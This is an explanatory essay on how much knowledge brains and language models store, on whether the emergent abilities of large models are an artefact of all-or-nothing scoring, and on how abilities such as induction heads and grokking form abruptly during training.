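*R* stands for the possible facts about the language, such as what a word might mean, and *D* for what the learner has heard or read. The table shows the results for an average adult speaker of English.

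| Knowledge of English | Best guess, bits | Lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Which sounds make up each word | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 553,809 to 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Sentence structure | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | about 12.5 million | about 0.8 to 40.8 million |

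Nearly all of the total comes from the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms. Mollica and Piantadosi represent each meaning as a region in a 300-dimensional space and allow one bit per dimension. For the lower bound, they assume that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to the words. There are 40,000! possible matchings (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 40,000), and specifying the right one takes 553,809 bits.

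The estimate for sentence structure comes from 111 textbook examples. A three-word sentence can be grouped into a tree in two ways, so identifying the right one takes one bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible trees, so identifying the right one takes 14 bits. For word frequency, 251 people judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6% of the time, about the accuracy expected if they sorted words into four frequency levels.

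At that total, a child learns nearly 2,000 bits about language every day for 18 years. At 2 bits per weight, this would fit into about 6 million weights, a twentieth of the number in the smallest GPT-3 model. But the estimate leaves out tone of voice, other people's accents and conversational conventions. It also leaves out people's knowledge of which words tend to follow others, which a language model needs because it is trained to predict the next word.

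### Hinton's comparison

In an interview broadcast by *60 Minutes* in October 2023, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, while the brain has about 100 trillion. He argued that these chatbots nevertheless hold far more knowledge than a person does, which suggests that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

Hinton went further that autumn at the *CBMM10 Panel*, a discussion held by MIT's CBMM, a centre for research on brains and machines. He said that artificial networks "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights" and are probably a better form of intelligence, one that could not evolve because it uses so much energy. This reversed his view of 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better.

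The numbers in his first premise are still reasonable. The largest models have grown since 2023, but most estimates for GPT-5.5 are between one and ten trillion weights. Even if it were two or three times that size, the brain would still have many times more connections.

A trillion weights would hold between 2 trillion and 3.6 trillion bits at the capacities measured for small language models. The next table compares this with the capacity of 100 trillion synapses under different assumptions about how much each one holds.

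| Assumption about the synapse | Bits per synapse | Brain total, trillion bits | Multiple of a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 | 470 | 130 to 235 |
| 24 unevenly filled sizes (Samavat and colleagues) | 4.1 | 410 | 114 to 205 |
| Highest estimate across mammals | 3.4 | 340 | 94 to 170 |
| Lowest estimate across mammals | 1.9 | 190 | 53 to 95 |
| Only large or small | 1 | 100 | 28 to 50 |
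| Same as a weight in Hopfield's network | 0.28 | 28 | 8 to 14 |

So the brain seems to have more storage capacity than a chatbot, even if each synapse holds very little. If anything, this strengthens Hinton's argument, because a brain with 130 times the capacity and less knowledge uses its capacity even less efficiently than the number of connections suggests.

Landauer estimated that a person stores a billion bits. A trillion-weight model at full capacity would hold 2,000 to 3,600 times as much in total, and at least 200,000 times as much per connection. The true ratios are probably much smaller, because this compares the most that a model could store with the least that a person must have stored. In addition, most facts on the web are too rare for a model to store them at 2 bits per weight.

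### Whether a synapse equals a weight

The 4.7 bits per synapse and the 2 to 3.6 bits per weight measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted how many sizes a synapse can have, while the figures for weights describe how much of the training data a model could reproduce. It is fairer to compare the 26 synapse sizes with the 16 bits that a weight usually takes up on a disk. A trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits, and the brain's 470 trillion bits is only 29 times as much. Comparing how much brains and models can recall would require knowing how much a full brain can recall per synapse, which nobody has measured.

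A synapse may also store less than a weight does. The two synapses in each matching pair behind the 2015 estimate hold nearly the same value, so counting both exaggerates how much the brain can store. Several synapses from the same axon can, however, be more useful than one. *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity* describes a model neuron to which each axon connects through several synapses, each with its own threshold. This neuron can learn to classify more patterns than one with a single synapse per axon, and a few synapses per axon are enough.

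Together, these corrections make the brain's capacity uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction once wiring is included. They are still far too small to close the gap between what the brain could hold and what Landauer found.

### What counts as knowledge

Hinton's second premise is true of facts that people write down. No person could match a current chatbot on questions spanning tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Portugal. But people also know what their friends' faces look like, how to catch a ball and where the light switches are in their homes. A written test doesn't measure most of this. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, argued at the same panel that at least some of people's skills must come from having a body.

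Many synapses must serve such abilities. The cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement, has more than four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, judging by the figures in *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks*. We can't infer its share of the synapses from this, because neurons differ greatly in how many they have. Large parts of the cortex also process vision, hearing and touch, though the same synapse may help us both see a dog and know what dogs are.

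Even without a count, we can see how much the answer depends on it. If only 10% of the brain's synapses stored the kind of knowledge people ask chatbots about, at 4.7 bits each they would hold 13 to 24 times as much as a trillion weights. At 1%, there would be a trillion such synapses, holding 1.3 to 2.4 times as much. The puzzle about connections would then disappear, although the chatbot would still know more facts. Even this comparison favours Hinton's critics a little, because a chatbot also uses some of its weights for other purposes, including grammar and computer code.

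### The learning rule or the training text

The last step in the argument is the weakest, because a chatbot differs from a person in how much it has read as well as in how it learns. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for the 8-billion-weight model mentioned earlier, has processed about 10 trillion words. A person who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear 4.2 billion words in 80 years, so the model has processed about 2,500 times as many. One would expect it to know more facts even if its learning rule were no better than the brain's.

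The text is also unusually good material to learn from. At the panel, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. People have spent decades producing and sorting the information on it, and AI developers found it ready to use. A child, by contrast, has to work out from sights and sounds that countries exist before learning that Portugal is one.

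Artificial networks often learn less from each exposure than people do. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach their full capacity, while the people in Brady's experiment saw each picture once. The tasks are too different for a ratio to mean much, but the results give no reason to think that gradient descent learns more efficiently from limited data than the brain does.

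Hinton disputes part of this. He argued at the panel that people had been comparing a student who already knows a great deal with a network that starts from nothing. A trained large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so the gap between it and the student is much smaller. This is a fair point about learning new tasks, but it doesn't apply to how the model acquired its knowledge during training.

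More text would not have helped if the learning rule could not have stored it. Gradient descent stores at least 2 bits in each weight of a transformer, which equals Gardner's limit for a single layer with the best possible weights. This is good evidence that artificial networks use their connections well. Researchers do not know whether the brain's learning rule could do the same, because by Landauer's estimate people do not live long enough to come close to filling their brains. A proper test would train two networks of the same size on the same data, one with the brain's rule and one with gradient descent, but neuroscientists do not know the brain's rule well enough to run this test.

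### Hinton's replies

Hinton has offered an explanation for why the brain uses so many connections for so little knowledge. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, he pointed out that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that people live for only about 10⁹ seconds, which gives about 100,000 synapses for every second of life. A language model has the opposite problem, with few connections and an enormous amount of text. In later talks, he has described backpropagation as good at squeezing a lot of experience into few connections, while the brain has to get as much as possible out of each experience.

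This makes the argument more plausible but also narrower. If connections are plentiful, a learner has no reason to economise on them, so low storage per synapse is not a fault. Landauer speculated in 1986 that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because they have far more hardware than stored information. The argument still supports the conclusion that artificial networks are better at storing a great deal in a limited number of connections, but not that they have a better way to learn.

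Whether people have little experience depends on what one counts. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* cites estimates by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while human behavior, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, runs at about 10. Over 80 years, the behavioral rate adds up to one bit for every 4,000 synapses, and the sensory rate to about 25,000 bits per synapse. Most sensory input is repetitive, since one moment's view is much like the last, but Hinton said in 2014 that only perception could supply enough information to set so many synapses.

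His other reply is that identical copies of a model can share what they learn. Developers can run thousands of copies on different pieces of text. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, the software averages these changes, and every copy then applies the average, so each one learns from what all of them have read. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, and one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another's brain. They have to talk instead, and at 10 bits per second, passing on the contents of a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 50,000 years.

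Hinton was still making this argument in July 2025, when he concluded in a Shanghai lecture that digital computation is better than biological computation if energy is cheap, because digital copies can share what they learn efficiently. This is a real advantage that people lack. But copying is a way to get through more text, so it supports the explanation that chatbots know more because they have read more. It is not evidence that a single network would store one person's experience better than a brain does.

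## How the choice of score can make steady progress look like a jump

The smaller GPT-3 models failed at three-digit addition partly because of the exact-match score OpenAI used, and not because they lacked capacity. Under this score, a model that gets two of three digits right scores the same as one that gets none right, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

### All-or-nothing answers

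Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and an error on one token makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that an answer of *k* tokens is completely right is then *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*ᵏ. The average number of wrong tokens is *k*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures behave very differently:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
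|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three errors from the average ten-token answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 90% to 99% removes less than one error but adds more than 50 points. Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the share that clear the hurdle rises steeply once their height gets close to a metre.

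Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, connected this effect to the scaling law. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, so *p* is *e* to the power of minus the loss. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights *N*, the exact-match score is

$$p^k = e^{-k\,(c/N)^{a}}$$

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Nothing in this formula changes abruptly. But when *k* is large and the horizontal axis is logarithmic, as it usually is in these plots, the score stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

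When answers are longer, the score also starts to rise only at larger model sizes. To score as well on an answer *k* times as long, a model needs a loss per token *k* times smaller, which takes *k* to the power 1/*a* times as many weights. If *a* is 0.5, a model needs 100 times as many weights to do as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor for answers with several fields that must all be right.

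Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. If errors tend to cluster in the same answers, whole answers are right more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, so the exact-match score equals *p* and rises as smoothly as the score for a single token. Outside that extreme, the formula is a good guide to the shape of the curve but not to exact values.

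Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even though the answer is a single letter. The usual score gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. With two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score on a question from 0 to 1. The total score jumps only if models pass this threshold on many questions at about the same scale. If the questions differ widely in difficulty, the average score rises gradually.

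### Successes too rare to measure

A test with 100 questions can only give scores in steps of one percentage point. A model that gets each token right half the time would succeed on about one ten-token answer in a thousand, so it would score zero on this test about 90% of the time. The test would need roughly 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one success. If an earlier model got each token right only 20% of the time, it would succeed about once in ten million attempts. The newer model is nearly ten thousand times as likely to succeed, yet a plot of the two models' scores on the 100-question test would probably show a flat line at zero.

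A researcher can write more questions or let the model try each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, took the second approach. They sampled answers until one was right, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate from the number of attempts. In a pilot, four small open models could solve most questions in two BIG-Bench tasks given enough attempts. One of these tasks, naming a film from a row of emoji, is a standard example of an emergent ability. In models they trained, the researchers measured success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size.

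Some of these successes could be luck. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", to reduce that risk. The method also doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which hides any small amount of real ability.

### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that three things could fully explain sharp jumps: all-or-nothing scoring, tests too small to detect rare successes, and too few large models to fill in the steep part of the curve. They first tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. With exact-match scoring, performance jumped with model size when the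 answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. Under this score, the models improved gradually with size.

They also generated more test questions and kept the exact-match score. All four models now did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*ᵏ predicts. This is better evidence than the change of score, because it shows small models making progress on the original measure. Still, as in OpenAI's own results, none of the other models was close in size to the largest one.

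For model families that were not open to the public, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that jumps that came from the models should appear under every reasonable score. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 scores. In the list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The 92% would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used one of those two scores anyway. The researchers also warned that, with so many combinations of task, score and model family, some curves would jump by chance. They write that there are about a million combinations, but their own figures give about 88,000.

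LaMDA's outputs were available, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored them directly. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This score takes the probability the model gives each option, subtracts the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), squares the differences and adds them up, so lower is better.

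In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in vision networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, the count rose sharply at a particular network size. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several characters right to earn one point. These results show that the choice of score can create a jump, but they don't prove that it created the jumps in language models. The researchers explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

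### Do the rescored curves still jump?

Berti and colleagues are not convinced that the jumps in arithmetic went away. They point out that several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the plots with extra test questions have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 1% to 10%. They are right that the rise is still large, but readers need the logarithmic axis to see that the small models were improving at all.

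They also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 = 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This objection is weaker, because someone adding by columns who writes 2724 has got three columns and both carries right, and has arguably done better than someone who writes 9731, which is off by only 7.

They object to the BIG-Bench survey's formula for detecting jumps, which divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a value above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. The cutoff seems too strict, but the survey doesn't depend on it alone, since the list Wei compiled by hand also showed jumps under only 4 of the 39 scores.

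The GPT-3 results for three-digit addition allow a rough check of both positions. If every answer consisted of three independent digits, the chance of getting one digit right would be the cube root of the exact-match score. That chance would be 11% for the smallest model, 21% for the model with 6.7 billion weights, 44% for the one with 13 billion and 93% for the largest, with 175 billion. Between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, the exact-match score rose 89-fold but the chance per digit rose only about 4.5-fold, so scoring accounts for much of the apparent jump. The chance per digit still improved faster among the larger models. It rose about 10 points between the smallest model and the one with 6.7 billion weights, a 54-fold increase in size, and 72 points between that model and the largest, a 26-fold increase. The per-digit figures are approximate because many of the sums have four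 digits and GPT-3 often treats several digits as one token.

Scores on other tasks jump even when models earn partial credit. Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic, the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transcription into the International Phonetic Alphabet. The translation example is weak because researchers measured it with BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown in simulations that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate changes a little. In its basic form, BLEU gives a zero to any text that shares no four-word run with the reference, however many single words match.

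Phonetic transcription is a better example. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that even the loss on the correct answer has a large kink on this task. The scoring explanation assumes that this loss improves smoothly and that the score distorts it, so changing the score wouldn't remove a kink in the loss itself.

Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. All-or-nothing scoring cannot produce such a curve from steady progress, because *p*ᵏ never falls while *p* is rising. Something about the models' answers on these tasks must get worse and then better.

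### A threshold in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the most systematic evidence for bends that remain when a different score is used, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller runs, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text, so their losses were comparable.

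Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Two of these four were collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The others were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its Chinese translation. All 28 smaller runs stayed close to guessing on these four.

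Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the models gave to the right option and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability also stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't come from getting better at answering the questions. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better because it is less overconfident, though neither uses any information from the question. The trained models got below 0.75 only after their loss passed the 2.2 threshold.

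The same reasoning casts doubt on the smooth LaMDA curves. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted Brier scores for four tasks, and Du and colleagues calculated what an uninformed guesser would score on each. Only the largest LaMDA model beat the guesser. Du and colleagues had to assume that the published scores were averages over the answer options, but if that is right, most of the smooth improvement came from the models guessing more cautiously.

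Even a continuous score can measure the wrong thing. Other researchers had found that the probability models gave to the correct options in BIG-Bench rose steadily with model size. Du and colleagues reply that the probability of the wrong options rose too. As a model gets better at French geography, "Paris" and "Lyon" both become likelier answers to a question about the capital. The model has learned the answer only when the gap between the two probabilities widens, which happened late in training in the earlier study.

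This makes the threshold on the two exams hard to dismiss as an effect of scoring. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain it either, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams differ from the reading test because they are harder. However, scores on the exams rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss was below 2.2. Du and colleagues didn't rescore the mathematics problems, so all-or-nothing marking may still explain the flat stretch there. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

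Later results also show abrupt changes on continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned invented biographies mixed into web text. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size, and at a certain share of biographies in the mixture, even when the researchers measured it by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Runs that differ only in their seed can also form two clusters that remain separate under continuous scores.

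Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues also describe, analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 open models and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks. This doesn't rule out jumps within individual model families, because the models came from many developers and had different training data. If each family improved suddenly but at a different size, the average over all of them would still be smooth.

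*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. That seems right. The scoring explanation works best for long answers that must be perfect, and for tests too small to detect rare successes. It helps least with multiple-choice exam questions, where a continuous score is easy to compute and the curve still bends when one is used. All-or-nothing marking also doesn't always produce a jump, since TriviaQA scores climb steadily even though the test uses exact match.

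### Why smooth curves can still be hard to forecast

Wei's main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is not clear why 37 should earn any credit. The same goes for a bank account number or a line of computer code. If a model goes from never producing working programs to usually producing them, its users gain something new, even if the number of errors per program fell steadily.

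This doesn't contradict the scoring explanation, which concerns the cause of the jump and not its importance. A developer who wants early warning can watch a continuous score even if customers care only about exact match. But the developer then has to convert the continuous score into an exact-match score, and small errors in the first become large errors in the second. Suppose the developer forecasts that the next model will get each token right 90% of the time, give or take five points. For a ten-token answer, the exact-match score could be anywhere between 20% and 60%. For a hundred-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 98% to 99.9% raises the exact-match score from 13% to 90%.

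The forecast per token may also be wrong. The formula uses the loss on one task's answers, which may not follow a simple curve as the average loss does. Hu and colleagues could test this because they had measured very small success rates. If the formula holds, plotting ln(−ln *P*), where *P* is the success rate, against ln *N* should give a straight line. They found straight lines on some tasks. On others the curve was smooth but bent, and improvement accelerated relative to the formula. On those tasks, a straight line fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones.

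Once the results for every model size are known, one can usually find a score under which they lie on a smooth curve, because any steadily rising set of points can be rescaled to form a straight line. It is much harder to choose the score beforehand and use it to predict the next point. Wei and colleagues reported in their 2022 paper that the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was flat, but they could not use this to predict when the accuracy would rise. Researchers have since made some successful forecasts with finer scores.

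Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine (2024). She said that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are "still unpredictable". The answer to an addition problem clearly consists of digits, but people may not know what steps are needed to find a bug in a large program, or how many, until a model or a person has found it. As Barak notes, a developer could then predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

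## How an ability forms abruptly during training

Some abilities appear abruptly during training even when researchers measure them with a continuous score, and even though gradient descent changes each weight only slightly at each step. This can happen because many abilities need several parts of a network to work together, and training barely strengthens a part that is useless without the others.

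### Two parts that are useful only together

The simplest example has two weights, *a* and *b*, and an output equal to their product. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − *ab*)². If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

so each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. Suppose both start at 0.01. Raising *a* to 0.02 then moves the output only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. If *b* were already 1, the same change would move the output from 0.01 to 0.02, a hundred times as far.

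Two weights that start equal stay equal. Writing *x* for both gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(1-x^2)$$

and the output *x*² follows an S-shaped curve:

| Output, % of target | Time, % of the time needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 61 |
| 50 | 81 |
| 90 | 100 |

The output stays below 1% of the target for the first 40% of the time and gains 80 percentage points in the last 39%. The same equation applies throughout, and no event sets off the rise. During the flat stretch, the output grows about tenfold in each fifth of the total time, so a plot of its logarithm would show steady progress. A single weight with the same target instead learns fastest at the start, reaching 10% of the target in the first 5% of the time it needs to reach 90%.

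Adding a third weight makes the delay much longer. If the output is the product of three weights that all start at 0.01, it stays below 1% of its final value for about 95% of the time it takes to learn. If two or more weights start at exactly zero, training never changes them, because no small change to any single weight affects the output.

A saddle point is a point where the loss is flat, although lower values exist nearby. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes theoretical work on networks without a threshold function. Training in these networks passes close to one saddle point after another, and the loss hardly moves near each one but falls quickly in between. Researchers have not fully established that realistic transformers learn the same way, but at least one of their abilities clearly depends on two parts.

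### Induction heads

Suppose a story introduces a character called Zora Blint, and "Zora" appears again two pages later. A reader would expect "Blint" to follow. A model that has never met this name has to get it from the prompt, and it can do so with two attention heads in different layers. If each name is one token, the process has three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Blint" now holds the information that "Zora" came just before.
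2. In a later layer, at the second "Zora", an induction head compares the current token with this information at every earlier position. The position of "Blint" matches, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies "Blint" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

Repeating these steps lets a model reproduce a whole passage. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it does not rely on memorised common pairs. As in the two-weight example, each part depends on the other. The induction head has nothing to match without the information that the previous-token head copies, and nothing else in this circuit uses that information.

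Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of its prompt. GPT-3 used in-context learning to solve sums after reading fifty examples. The researchers measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative difference means the model benefits more from the text in between.

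Researchers tracked 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early on, and induction heads formed in the same short period. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts this period between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The training loss showed only a small bump, because it averages over many other things the models were learning.

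Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer to let a head match against the previous token directly, without a separate previous-token head. This is like starting one of the two weights in the example at 1. With the alteration, one-layer models acquired this kind of in-context learning, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is strong evidence that the difficulty of forming the circuit had caused the delay.

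The researchers also switched off induction heads in small trained models, which greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models they had mainly correlational evidence. Later experiments have extended the causal evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Artificial sequences make the test clean, but the results do not show how much of in-context learning on ordinary text depends on these heads.

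The delay also depends on the length of the text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and proved that training moved its weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these directions accounted for how the induction head formed. The time until it formed grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadrupled the time.

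A model's score can change abruptly even when each attention head changes gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network masters its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in small transformers in 2022 and called it grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside the network during the delay.

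Researchers trained a transformer to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon got all of these pairs right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%.

The trained network turns out to add by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. Each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms

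$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where *k* takes five values. In the main network these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. A single value of *k* would not separate the answers well, because some wrong answer would get 0.998. But different wrong answers come close for different values of *k*, so the sum puts the right answer clearly ahead. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, it fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

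Once the team knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies left in, to measure how well the rotation method works by itself, and then with only those five removed, to measure how well the network does without it. Both measures changed continuously before the accuracy on new pairs jumped.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. It then builds the rotation method while still depending on memorised answers. Finally, it loses the memorised answers. The jump comes during this cleanup, when the general method already exists. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which drowns out much of the general one until the cleanup.

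The cleanup depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Grokking did not occur in these networks without weight decay or a similar pressure towards small weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which the memorising and general solutions compete and weight decay favours the one that can give the same answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs more weight for each additional example, while a general method needs the same amount for any number of examples. The theory therefore predicts that a network that has learned the general method will return to memorising if it continues training on a small enough set of examples, and experiments confirmed this.

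Grokking is the clearest case of steady progress behind a sudden result, but it may be a poor guide to when abilities appear in language models, which train on far more data and repeat it far less. Nanda and colleagues also could not have used their measures to predict the jump in the first network they studied, because they needed the finished network to find out which frequencies mattered.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

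In grokking, the training loss is already low when the ability appears. In language models, researchers more often see the loss on a particular task fall suddenly during training, as it did when induction heads formed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models lack the right attention patterns until the loss falls.

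They used Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. The team studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each, which makes 50 training runs. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The four tasks were simple:

- In copying, the prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply.
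- In-context repetition requires the model to complete a word it has already seen, such as "attention" after "atten".
- Pattern completion requires the next entry in a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification uses sentences about two people. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, the next word should be "Mary".

The researchers counted an ability as present if the right token was the model's most likely next token. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never met this criterion, while all twenty models with 160 or 410 million weights did. Models of the same size learned at very different times depending on the seed, but larger models learned earlier on average. With most seeds, models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) never learned to identify the indirect object.

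The probability of the right token stayed very low until one checkpoint and had jumped by the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because probability is continuous. But early progress can still go unnoticed, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% is hard to see on an ordinary plot, as in the two-weight example. The change could also have been gradual, because the checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, which is less than 1% of training but about 2 billion tokens.

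Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint to the earlier one. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded how each head divided its attention among the tokens. They then ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint and forced one head to use the pattern recorded from the later checkpoint, without changing any weights. After testing every head this way, they selected up to 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token and replaced the patterns of those heads together.

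The earlier checkpoint could now do most of what the later one could. Replacing more heads generally worked better, so the ability depended on more than one head. For copying, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, the two parts of an induction circuit. Before the jump, these heads had spread their attention almost evenly. On the sentence about Mary and John, one head gave much of its attention to "John" before the jump and most of it to "Mary" afterward, so training had corrected an existing pattern.

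The experiment shows that the earlier model could already use the right information once that information reached the right position. However, the intervention nearly supplied the answer, because the pattern pointed to "Mary" and the model only had to copy that word. The team also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The result would be more convincing if heads chosen on some prompts restored the ability on others.

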